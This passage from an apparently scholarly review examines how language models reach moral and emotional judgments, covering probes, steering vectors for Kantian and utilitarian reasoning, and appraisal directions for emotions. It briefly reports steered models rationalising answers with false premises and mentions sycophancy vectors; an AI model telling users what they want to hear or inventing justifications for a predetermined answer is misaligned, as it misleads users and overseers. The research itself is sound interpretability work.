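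Moral dilemmas could resemble either task. Judging ordinary behaviour is easy for these models, and reasoning first changed their accuracy on it by less than three percentage points. The probe may also be reading something other than a decision. If the behaviour in the prompt is cruel, the hidden state will probably contain information about its badness, and that information would predict the answer whether or not the model had settled on one. (Liga and colleagues found a direction for good versus bad that affected judgments of every kind they tested.)

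Steering gives better evidence that the direction affects the answer. When Cox and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states, the models often changed their answers, and more often than when the researchers added a random direction of the same length. In one example, the steered model supported its new answer by asserting that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the model stated correct premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. This resembles Haidt's picture of reasoning as justification. But the researchers steered the models throughout their reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the state before the reasoning was enough to determine the answer.

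They also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Putting a deliberate mistake in the reasoning changed more answers, including over half of those about anachronisms in every model. A model can therefore reach an answer without written reasoning and still give a different one when the written reasoning supports it.

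Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool, a non-moral question. A probe predicted the decision well before any reasoning appeared. At the greatest strength they tried, steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it could not, but when steered it produced reasoning in favour of setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

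Another difficulty is that probes that read hidden states during the reasoning may detect the answer a model is about to mention rather than the one it will eventually give. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and analysed only those the model went on to solve. They took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to identify the candidate the model was about to name, and another to identify its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was correct 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 per cent by chance. The second was correct 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent by chance.

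A probe that only detects the word a model is about to write could mislead someone testing dual-process theory. Suppose a model writes that pushing the stranger feels wrong, then that five lives are at stake, and finally that the push is justified. A probe just before "wrong" might indicate a deontological verdict, and a probe near the end a utilitarian one. The researcher might mistake these results for an automatic reaction that reasoning later overrode.

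The finding does not always hold. With a different model, task and type of probe, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate, and they do not know which change was responsible. The confound is also less of a threat to Cox and colleagues, because their models were about to begin an explanation rather than name an answer. In the puzzles, a probe on the hidden state before any reasoning did no better than chance at predicting the final answer. Whether a model has an answer ready in advance seems to depend a good deal on the task, and none of these studies tested a dilemma like the footbridge.

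### Moral reasoning that changes framework

Even when the written reasoning matters, it may not divide neatly into two kinds. Huang and colleagues had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate it from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. A scoring model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics (the right act is what a person of good character would do), and two theories that base morality on agreement between people.

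Across about 3,600 responses from three models, the highest-scoring theory changed from one step to the next between 55.4 and 57.7 per cent of the time. Only 16 to 18 per cent of the responses kept the same leading theory throughout. But the leading theories averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. With margins that small, a slight change of emphasis is enough to change the leader, so the frequent changes may not reflect a conflict between moral systems.

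The order of the steps does not match an override by controlled reasoning either. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step. GPT-5 then returned to deontology and Llama-3.3-70B to virtue ethics, while Qwen2.5-72B remained utilitarian. Huang and colleagues note that the instruction to evaluate from several perspectives may have prompted a comparison of costs and benefits. They also fixed the number of steps and the purpose of each, so the sequence partly reflects their design.

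A separate experiment with six OpenAI models suggests that mixing moral theories can be useful. When the models reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, their accuracy on labelled scenarios averaged 60.8 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent when they reasoned in steps but were restricted to a single theory. This looks more like a person drawing on several considerations than like theories competing to determine the verdict, since removing the competition might have been expected to improve accuracy. However, accuracy here means agreement with people's labels, which may themselves reflect a mixture of theories.

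### Two components in one forward pass

The remaining possibility is that two sets of components compete while the model produces a single word. This mapping doesn't require a difference in speed or a chain of thought, so it fits the version of the theory that Greene now defends. None of the studies described here has isolated two competing moral processes in a model. Samway and colleagues classified written reasons, Cox and colleagues found a direction for the answer as a whole, and Huang and colleagues read ethical theories from hidden states without showing that separate components produce opposing verdicts. Researchers have also steered models towards Kantian or utilitarian reasoning, but this doesn't show that the two compete when nobody is steering the model.

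A test could start from four prompts that vary the act and the number of lives separately. Here are invented scores for the verdict, where a higher score means that "wrong" is more likely:

| | Saves five people | Saves nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger | 1 | 4 |
| Hitting the switch | −1 | 2 |

In this example, pushing adds 2 to the score and saving five people subtracts 3. Under the minimal definition in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, two processes are distinct if the conditions that influence them do not completely overlap. In a network, a researcher could look for one set of components whose removal eliminates the effect of pushing but preserves the effect of saving five people, and another set whose removal does the opposite. The researcher should use some dilemmas to choose the components and others to test them.

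Finding both sets would show that information about the act and information about the lives affect the verdict by separate routes, but not that those routes compete, because the invented scores are only added together, as in the additive model of Moral Machine decisions. Evidence of competition would also require finding the component that settles conflicts, which need not be specifically moral. Greene draws an analogy with the Stroop task, so a component that also helped a model ignore a misleading word in a question about colours would fit the theory well.

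Testing Cushman's version requires another pair of prompts, one in which the stranger dies and one in which the stranger survives the fall unhurt. Components that track outcomes should respond very differently to the two prompts, while components that hold something like a stored value for pushing should respond almost equally to both. A language model has no experience of pushing anyone, so any value it has stored must come from how people write about pushing. The researcher would also have to check that these components respond to the act when the story describes it without the word "push".

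## Testing whether a steering direction carries one ethical framework

A steering vector that makes a model's answers more Kantian may also make them more utilitarian, which complicates using steering as a shortcut for finding two competing processes. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the model's hidden states and the answers begin to appeal to duties and universal rules. If they measure only Kantian content, they will miss any increase in utilitarian content and may wrongly conclude that the vector represents Kantian deontology alone.

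A steering vector meant to carry one ethical framework can easily carry ethical reasoning in general because of how researchers build it. They often run a model on the same dilemmas under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, then subtract the average hidden states. Only the second instruction asks for ethical theory, and it asks for Kant's in particular. The vector contains both differences, so adding it could produce more ethical argument of every kind. Some measures can't detect this general increase. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, steered a model towards different ethical schools and used other models to assign each response to one of eight schools. With one label per response, a response that became both more Kantian and more utilitarian would look like a shift towards one school or no change.

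### Branch points between two frameworks

The strongest evidence for separate directions comes from Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci's *Where Paths Split* (2026). They reasoned that deontology and utilitarianism often conflict on what to do, so a model might have internal points where it adopts one or the other. They looked for layers where the model uses the same attention heads for both frameworks but different feed-forward neurons.

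To find the shared heads, they trained two probes on each head's output to predict labels from ETHICS, one for questions about duty and one for questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. They counted a head as shared if its probes predicted both sets of labels well enough. They counted a neuron as deontological if the pattern it responds to was similar enough to the vector that makes the model write the first token of "deontology", and identified utilitarian neurons the same way using "utilitarianism". To push the model towards utilitarianism, they recalculated the purely deontological neurons as if the shared heads had produced no output, and left all other neurons unchanged.

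The criterion for a "branch point" was loose, although the term suggests a few precise locations. Any difference between the two sets of neurons was enough, and Llama-2-7B had at least one shared head in 25 of its 32 layers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The model had to give a verdict and then one sentence of justification starting "From a", followed by the name of one of the two frameworks. Their main score uses the model's probabilities at that point:

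utilitarian share = *p*("utilitarianism") / [*p*("utilitarianism") + *p*("deontology")]

These are the average shares, in per cent:

| Model | No intervention | Deontological neurons suppressed | Utilitarian neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

Five of the six changes are large and in the expected direction. The exception is Vicuna, where suppressing the deontological neurons made answers naming utilitarianism less frequent. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response, but the change is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

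They then added finer control. In each branch-point layer they found a direction *u* along which the hidden states vary a lot under the utilitarian setting and little under the deontological one, and a direction *d* with the opposite property. As the model writes, they make the smallest change to the hidden state *h* that satisfies

*d*·*h* − *u*·*h* = ln (target share of deontology / target share of utilitarianism)

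where *d*·*h* is the projection score of *h* on *d*. For a target of 80 per cent utilitarian, the right-hand side is ln (0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, so the score on *d* has to be 1.39 lower than the score on *u*. In Llama-2-7B the measured share was within 5 percentage points of all 11 targets. Stating the desired weights in the prompt worked almost perfectly for targets of 0 and 100 per cent but badly in between. When the prompt asked for 40 per cent, the share was about 10.

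This precisely controls which name the model writes, but it is less clear whether it controls the reasoning. The two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so any increase in one framework's share means an equal decrease in the other's. Yuan and colleagues also chose the neurons by their similarity to the two names, so suppressing those neurons might affect the names more than anything else. Once the model has written "utilitarianism", the word can prompt utilitarian reasons just as an instruction would.

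Two further checks suggest that the effect goes beyond the frameworks' names. In the first, human annotators judged that the justification matched the named framework in 81 of 100 sentences from Llama-2 and 85 of 100 from Vicuna. They did not judge whether it would also have suited the other framework, which it often might. In the second, Llama-2 chose between a principle of never violating rights and a principle of maximizing welfare, without seeing either framework's name. Its choices followed the targets closely, with 60 per cent utilitarian answers for a target of 60 and 35 per cent for a target of 40. The second check is better evidence, although its question was about general principles rather than a particular case.

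*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) offers a second argument for a separate direction. Shi asked three models whether an act was acceptable, either "given the social rule that" some norm holds or "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". One direction tracked which kind of question the model had received and was almost unrelated to whether the correct answer was "acceptable". Adding it shifted the verdicts more than twice as far as adding either of two random vectors. But on 32 new questions, a probe for the kind of question was right only 19 times, while a keyword search was right 24 times. The direction may therefore depend a good deal on the wording of the original questions.

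### A rival vector as the control

A random vector is a weak comparison because it doesn't encode a request for an ethical theory. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a stricter comparison, the competing-target test. The researcher builds a vector for a rival framework in the same way and checks whether it works as well as the original. If a utilitarian vector makes answers as Kantian as a Kantian vector does, neither vector should be labeled with its framework's name.

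Xu and Sun built both vectors from 64 published dilemmas and scenarios, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At layer 20 of 32, they compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt under two instructions. The neutral instruction asked for a decision and its reasons, and the other also named and defined a framework. They then steered the models on new situations and had another language model score every answer for both frameworks. For each framework, an answer could get 0 to 2 points for the standard it used, 0 to 2 for applying that standard to the situation and 0 to 2 for how well it supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by 6 gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer got no points for merely naming a framework, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' measure.

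The result of the test is the specificity, the average advantage of the right vector over the wrong one:

specificity = ½ × [(Kantian score with Kantian vector − Kantian score with utilitarian vector) + (utilitarian score with utilitarian vector − utilitarian score with Kantian vector)]

Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
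| Kantian vector | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.12, but the wrong vector would have produced nearly all of that gain. The specificity is only ½ × [(0.62 − 0.60) + (0.61 − 0.60)] = 0.015.

Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point scale. To call the vectors interchangeable, they required the upper end of the estimate's one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval to lie below 1/12. Failing to detect a difference was not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one. To check that the scoring could tell the frameworks apart, they ran the same comparison with written instructions in place of vectors.

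Pooled over 32 new situations, with vectors built from the average difference and added at the larger of the two main strengths, the results were:

| Model | Separation by instructions | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound | Pairs of identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90–0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97–0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

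Instructions raised the score for the requested framework and lowered the score for the other. The steering vectors either moved both scores in the same direction or hardly moved them. In the last column, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word, so no scoring method could have distinguished them.

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy and scored 0.83 for both frameworks. When the instruction named Kantian deontology, the model made the same choice but argued from universal laws, and the scores became 1.00 and 0.00. With either steering vector, the answer was almost the same as without steering, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

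This example also raises a doubt, because vectors that have no effect will look interchangeable. The largest strength in the main experiment was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' natural size, which is the size of the average difference that produced them. In Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as the unsteered answer. Xu and Sun therefore repeated the comparison at full and double size. In OLMo, two pairs of vectors then exceeded the margin, with specificities of 0.12 and 0.14. But in both pairs the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it further. No pair at these sizes produced more than about a sixth of the separation that instructions produced.

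The scoring is also weak. A second language model put the main results in the same categories, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34, and Xu and Sun had no human ratings. Still, the scores must distinguish at least the clear cases, because the instructions produced such a large separation.

### Splitting the vectors into shared and specific parts

The two vectors behave alike because they point in nearly the same direction. Xu and Sun write the Kantian vector *v*ₖ and the utilitarian vector *v*ᵤ as

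*v*ₖ = *s* + *d* and *v*ᵤ = *s* − *d*

where *s* = (*v*ₖ + *v*ᵤ)/2 is the shared part and *d* = (*v*ₖ − *v*ᵤ)/2 is the specific part. (This *d* is not Yuan and colleagues' deontological direction.)

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with *v*ₖ = (5, 3) and *v*ᵤ = (3, 5). Then *s* = (4, 4) and *d* = (1, −1). The squared length of each *v* is 25 + 9 = 34, of which *s* accounts for 16 + 16 = 32 and *d*, the specific part, accounts for 1 + 1 = 2, or about 6 per cent. The cosine between the two *v* vectors is (15 + 15)/34 ≈ 0.88.

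These invented vectors are close to the real ones. In the three models, the average cosine was 0.85 to 0.90, and the specific part made up 5 to 8 per cent of the squared norm. The directions for different moral foundations in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* overlapped far less.

The shared part aligned well with the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, and less well with the effect of an irrelevant paragraph as long as the framework definitions. Three other ethical theories also shared it. It isn't purely ethical, though, because instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had a large part in common as well, and that part had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical one. Much of what looked like Kantian deontology therefore seems to be a request to answer from some specified point of view.

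A small share of the squared length doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) makes this point about vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Xu and Sun tested the effect by adding the specific direction alone. At its natural size, it produced about a tenth of the separation that instructions did, which was no more than a random direction produced when it was as long as the full framework vectors. At larger sizes, it reached between a quarter and four tenths before the answers became too incoherent or inaccurate, while a random direction of comparable size reached at most an eighth. The models seem to have some direction that distinguishes the two frameworks, but the shared part outweighs it in vectors built the usual way.

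Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had much less in common, with a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5. If the two vectors were equally long, the part specific to each tone would make up 25 to 40 per cent of the vector's squared length. At double size, the tone vectors passed the test in all three models, with specificities of 0.22 to 0.28. This control shows that the method can find separate vectors when they exist, which makes the failure on ethical frameworks harder to blame on steering in general.

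The same problem appears with workplace values such as confidentiality and innovation. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) first built a vector for each value by contrasting responses that followed all the relevant values with responses that violated them. The cosines between these vectors were 0.91 to 0.94, and the vectors seemed to represent compliance in general. When the researchers instead contrasted two prompts that differed only in whether they listed the value, the absolute cosines fell to between 0.09 and 0.45. They still did not gain independent control over each value, so reducing the overlap between vectors is apparently not enough to separate their effects.

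### How far the two studies conflict

Yuan and colleagues report precise control over the choice between two frameworks, while Xu and Sun call the frameworks' vectors interchangeable. Much of this disagreement arises because the two teams contrasted different things. Xu and Sun's main vectors run from a neutral instruction to a framework, so they include the part the frameworks share. Yuan and colleagues steer between the frameworks, which cancels the shared part. In the example above, subtracting the utilitarian vector from the Kantian one gives (5, 3) − (3, 5) = (2, −2), which is 2*d*.

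One of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons also supports this. When they took their directions from prompts that named each framework, instead of from the suppressed neurons, they largely failed to control Llama-2-7B. Even with a target of 0 per cent utilitarian, the model's utilitarian share was about 50 per cent. Their usual method uses directions chosen to exclude variation common to both settings, which is a sensible way to avoid the shared part.

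Xu and Sun also tested a direction between the frameworks and got modest separation. But they used a simple average difference at one layer, whereas Yuan and colleagues used a different kind of direction in many layers and adjusted the size of the change at every step. The two teams also tested different models. Yuan and colleagues' more elaborate method might pass the competing-target test, or it might mainly control the framework name after "From a", which then shapes the rest of the answer. To find out, someone could apply their method to prompts that don't ask for the name of a framework, and score each free answer for both frameworks.

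Another result fits either possibility. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but the directions could substitute for one another when the researchers intervened, though not always equally well. A probe might therefore distinguish frameworks that steering can't separate. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that probes trained on one framework often failed on another, which counts against a single scale from bad to good. They later found a problem with the probes, which relied partly on surface features of the test questions that differ between frameworks.

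### Philosophical theories and psychological mechanisms

Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism are theories about which acts are right and were not meant to describe how people reach moral judgments. Dual-process theorists use the same labels for kinds of judgment and propose a mechanism for each, so it is easy to confuse the philosophical theories with the psychological ones.

In Greene's account, people who reject pushing the stranger off the footbridge are mostly responding to an automatic aversion. An instruction to apply Kantian deontology instead calls for an explicit argument from a principle, which would count as controlled reasoning in a person. Because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors both come from requests for this kind of reasoning, their similarity is no evidence against Greene's link between deliberation and utilitarian judgment. A clean separation would not have supported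 the link either.

Shi avoids the problem by speaking of "rule-based" and "consequence-based" questions. Shi argues that a model that separates them has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Xu and Sun's vectors could have similarly plain names, such as "the difference between a request to apply Kant's theory and a neutral request", which is clumsy but doesn't imply a mechanism.

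In the teacher's case, OLMo's unsteered answer mentioned honesty, due process and the risk of harming an innocent student, and scored equally well as Kantian and as utilitarian reasoning. A Kantian and a utilitarian can often accept the same considerations, so a model may judge many cases without choosing between the theories. Cases where the theories disagree about the verdict, such as a lie that would save a life, would better test whether and where a model makes that choice. Xu and Sun scored the reasons in each answer, not the verdict, so their study doesn't show whether a vector could separate the frameworks in those cases.

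The competing-target test would also suit steering vectors for moral foundations. A loyalty vector should raise concern for loyalty more than an authority vector does.

In their last experiment, Xu and Sun replaced the hidden state at the end of a neutral prompt, at every layer, with the state the model would have had under a framework's instruction. The model's probabilities for its first word were then exactly the same as under the instruction, but the rest of the answer showed at most a tenth of the usual separation. The model evidently keeps using the words of the instruction as it writes. If so, no vector taken from the end of the prompt can capture the instruction's full effect, and the attention heads that carry information from the instruction to each new word are a better place to look for how a model applies Kant's theory.

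## Testing for appraisals

Suppose a dog gets out through an open gate and a car kills it. The owner will probably feel guilty if she left the gate open, angry if a neighbour did, and sad if a storm blew it open. According to appraisal theory, her emotion depends on her evaluation, or appraisal, of who or what caused the loss. This appraisal also matters for moral judgment, because guilt and anger usually involve blame and sadness usually doesn't.

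### Causes of emotions or parts of them

Appraisal theory took much of its present form in the 1980s. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall times when they felt particular emotions and to rate, for example, how pleasant each situation was and how much effort it required. Klaus Scherer described an emotion as a process with several components, including appraisal, bodily changes, an urge to act and a conscious feeling.

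Theorists disagree about whether appraisals cause emotions or form part of them. If the owner's anger consists of a feeling and an urge to shout at the neighbour, her judgment that the neighbour is responsible can cause it. If her anger includes that judgment, as on Scherer's view, the judgment can cause the other components but not the anger as a whole. Ratings alone can't settle the disagreement, since someone who is already angry may look for a person to hold responsible.

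If appraisals come before emotions, information about responsibility might become readable in earlier layers of a network than information about anger, and changing the responsibility information should change the anger information. If appraisals are instead part of the emotion, the directions for responsibility and anger should overlap, so steering along one would partly steer along the other.

### Where a model settles on an emotion

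*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed search for appraisals inside language models. It uses 6,800 short descriptions of events. The writer of each description chose the emotion the event caused from a list of 13 and rated the event on 23 appraisals. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" reported pride and rated the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which someone else caused it. Another writer, who described a housemate attacking with a knife, reported fear and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

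Each prompt gave the models two solved examples and then a new description, and the model's answer was the one of 13 labels with the highest probability as the next word. The models' answers matched the writer's own label at least about 40 per cent of the time. Other people who read the descriptions matched it about 50 per cent of the time, and guessing would match it about 7 per cent of the time.

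Tak and colleagues then kept only the examples where model and writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model, so that they could study the task in cases where the model performs it well. This is reasonable, but the remaining stories are probably the more typical ones, in which appraisals and emotions match in the expected way. The writer's label and the model's answer are also identical in every remaining example, so an emotion probe could be decoding either one.

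In ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, probe accuracy consistently rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it levelled off at about layer 10. A slightly more complex probe was considerably more accurate in the early layers, so some of the information is already there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

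To test causation, the researchers patched activations from one story into another with a different emotion and checked whether the model's answer for the second story changed to the first story's emotion. Copying the output of the attention heads worked only in a few middle layers, 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B. Copying the output of the feed-forward neurons worked in slightly later layers. Layer 9 was also the first in which the last position drew mainly on emotionally important words. Heads in these layers seem to collect the relevant parts of the story for the neurons to process.

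When the task was instead to name the first word of the description, the final layers mattered most, so the prompt format alone doesn't explain the middle layers' importance. But naming the first word doesn't require understanding the story. The same heads might matter just as much for a question about where the event took place, and Liga and colleagues' results on moral verdicts are a reason to check.

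### Isolating one appraisal

To find a direction for each appraisal, Tak and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the writer's rating from the hidden state *h*:

predicted rating = *v*·*h* + *b*

The weights *v* serve as the appraisal's direction, and *b* is a constant. But appraisals are correlated. Events that other people cause are often unpleasant in this kind of material, so a direction for other-agency may also partly represent unpleasantness. If adding that direction makes the model answer "anger", the unpleasantness could be responsible.

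The researchers therefore removed from each direction whatever the other appraisals' directions could reproduce:

*z* = *v* − *Pv*

Here *Pv* is the closest match to *v* that a weighted sum of the other directions can produce. With only one other direction *u*, it is

*Pv* = [(*v*·*u*) / (*u*·*u*)] × *u*

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers, with vectors *v* = (1, −3) for other-agency and *u* = (1, 1) for pleasantness. Then *v*·*u* = 1 − 3 = −2 and *u*·*u* = 2, so *Pv* = −1 × (1, 1) = (−1, −1), and *z* = (1, −3) − (−1, −1) = (2, −2). Adding *v* to a hidden state would lower its score on *u* by 2, making the event seem less pleasant, while adding *z* would leave that score unchanged because *z*·*u* = 2 − 2 = 0.

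The researchers then steered the model with *z*, rescaled to length 1. A negative strength weakens the appraisal.

This method controls only for the appraisals in the set, a selection from the 23. If stories about other people's actions also tend to describe worse injuries, and no appraisal in the set captures that, *z* will still contain information about injury severity. The method also holds pleasantness constant only at the layer where the researcher intervenes, and later layers may change it.

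### Steering at layer 9

Tak and colleagues tried these interventions at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The clearest results came at layer 9:

| Change to the hidden state | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|
| More other-agency | Anger |
| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| More pleasantness | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasantness | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| More pleasantness, more other-agency | Joy |
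| More pleasantness, less other-agency | Pride |
| Less pleasantness, more other-agency | Anger |
| Less pleasantness, less other-agency | Guilt, fear |

The paper is inconsistent about the combination of pleasantness and other-agency. According to the main text, promoting both produced pride and no more joy, but according to the caption of the accompanying figure it produced joy. The appendix resolves this, since there the pride appears when pleasantness goes up and other-agency goes down. That also makes more sense, because people are proud of what they did themselves. The main text apparently left out the word "demoting". (It contains a similar slip elsewhere, where guilt belongs to pleasant situations and pride to unpleasant ones.)

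These results are hard to explain if the model has only a single scale from good to bad. Guilt and anger are both unpleasant, yet pushing other-agency one way favoured guilt and the other way favoured anger. A general disruption of the model wouldn't produce this pattern either, although a comparison with random directions would have made that conclusion more certain.

The results don't fully match the dog example. When nobody else is responsible, the owner may have left the gate open or a storm may have opened it, so weakening other-agency could lead to either guilt or sadness. The model's answers moved towards guilt. Its direction for other-agency may therefore run from "someone else did it" to "I did it", without representing events that nobody caused. Tak and colleagues use self-agency to illustrate the difference between guilt and sadness, but they report steering experiments only for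 pleasantness, other-agency and predictability.

It is less clear whether the model works out the appraisals first. In early layers, the directions for appraisals resembled those for the emotions that usually accompany them, but by the last layer the resemblance had almost disappeared. Tak and colleagues infer that appraisals provide a foundation for the emotions and then separate from them. But appraisals were hard to read in the early layers, where the resemblance was greatest, and they became fully readable at about the same depth as emotions. The training labels alone could also create some resemblance. If most joyful stories are rated as very pleasant, probes for joy and pleasantness will learn partly the same direction.

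Interventions in the last layers had little effect, which Tak and colleagues attribute to this separation. Hidden states also have larger norms in later layers, so a step of fixed size changes them proportionally less. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because adding an emotion's own direction still changed the answer in later layers.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals. Steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses a representation of who was responsible to produce "anger". A researcher could test this by removing the other-agency direction from the model's activations as it processes unaltered stories about a careless neighbour, then checking whether "anger" becomes less likely.

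### Models that neglect responsibility

Behavioural studies give some reason to doubt that models normally take this route. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wrote 432 vignettes based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. The vignettes varied the outcome, whether the main character considered it fair, and whom the character held accountable. Four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's o3-mini, rated the character's emotions.

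The outcome and its fairness clearly affected the models' ratings, but accountability had very little effect. Some models gave high ratings for anger whenever the vignette mentioned unfairness, even if both players had cooperated. When the models had to choose one of six emotions, 52 to 58 per cent of their choices agreed with appraisal theory, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

This seems to contradict the steering results, since accountability is close to what Tak and colleagues call other-agency. Both results could be right if a model has a direction that can change its answer but makes little use of it when reading a story. The design may also hide some of the effect. In a game where one player betrays another, "unfair" already implies that the other player is responsible, and the six emotions include regret but not guilt. The study compared results with the theory's predictions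 rather than with the answers of people who read the same vignettes, so it shows a departure from appraisal theory but not necessarily from human judgment.

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) compare models with people in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events, in which the writers also explained their appraisals, and had five observers interpret each of 500 accounts. Where writer and observer disagreed about an appraisal, the researchers gave the model first the writer's explanation and then the observer's, and checked whether its answers changed in the same way as the human ratings. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the ones that predicted emotions well did not always respond correctly to the change in explanation. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models rely on associations between situations and emotions rather than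 on appraisals.

Models can also follow the theory more neatly than people do. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 people and eight models imagined themselves in everyday situations and rated them on 17 of Smith and Ellsworth's appraisal questions. A simple classifier then predicted which of 15 emotions each situation represented from the ratings alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models'. Averaging over few raters makes the human data noisy, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. Human emotion is much less tidy, so finding tidy appraisal directions in a network does not prove that the network closely resembles it.

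### Emotion representations in larger models

Tak and colleagues ran their appraisal experiments on a model with only a billion parameters. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, applied the same projection method to eight models with up to 32 billion. They studied jealousy of someone else's success, which psychologists trace to the appraisals that the other person did better (superiority) and that the activity matters to one's self-image (relevance). As a control, they built a direction for whether the event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

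Strengthening the appraisals of superiority or relevance raised the models' ratings of jealousy, and weakening them lowered the ratings. The placebo, a weekday direction, had almost no effect, but it is a weak control because a weekday has no emotional content. A direction for some other misfortune, such as illness, would better test whether the two appraisals are specific to jealousy.

Shou and Guan also describe relevance as a multiplier, as in the human theory, where failing at something unimportant arouses little jealousy however well others do. Their regression can't show this because it only adds the two appraisals together, so greater relevance would raise the jealousy score even when everyone failed. If the appraisals were multiplied, relevance would have no effect unless someone else had done better.

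For larger commercial models, the main evidence concerns emotions rather than appraisals. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The representations tracked how positive or negative a conversation was, and changing them changed what the model wrote. Goldenberg objects that these representations are consistent and distinct, whereas human emotions have variable patterns in the brain. Goldenberg also argues that the representations affect the output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation the way human emotions do.

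*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about such findings. The Anthropic researchers had built their directions from stories that never named the emotion, so that the directions wouldn't just detect emotion words. But a story about desperation might describe a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested, and many of those words often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. The critics represented similar stories by averaging fixed vectors for their words, which take no account of word order or context. This was enough to identify the emotions, even in stories on new topics. The same doubt applies to probes for appraisals, though not to the evidence from steering. A probe for other-agency could score well by detecting words such as "housemate" and "boss".

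One way around the problem is to keep the text the same and change only the hidden states. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) did this for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is. In one experiment, a model wrote passages about different zones without any steering. The researchers then produced its hidden states for the same text twice, once with steering towards a pleasant or unpleasant state and once without, and turned the steering off before the model chose between the zones. The difference in hidden states influenced the choice, while random directions had much smaller effects. Pleasantness can therefore affect a model's decisions without first affecting its words. The experiment can't show whether this amounts to an appraisal of the model's own well-being.

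### From emotion to moral verdict

Tak and colleagues confirmed in one small model that strengthening other-agency, the appraisal that someone else caused an event, favours anger. Appraisal theory also predicts that moral verdicts will shift towards "wrong", but neither they nor the later studies added an appraisal direction and then asked for a moral verdict, so the step from appraisal to moral judgment seems untested.

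A researcher could test this fairly simply by taking stories like the one about the dog, strengthening other-agency with pleasantness removed, and asking the model whether the neighbour did something wrong. If the verdict became harsher, the researcher could repeat the intervention while holding the hidden state's score for anger constant. If the verdict still changed, the appraisal would be affecting it by some route other than anger, as Landy and Kupfer's proposal allows. If it no longer changed, the effect would probably depend on the model's representation of anger.

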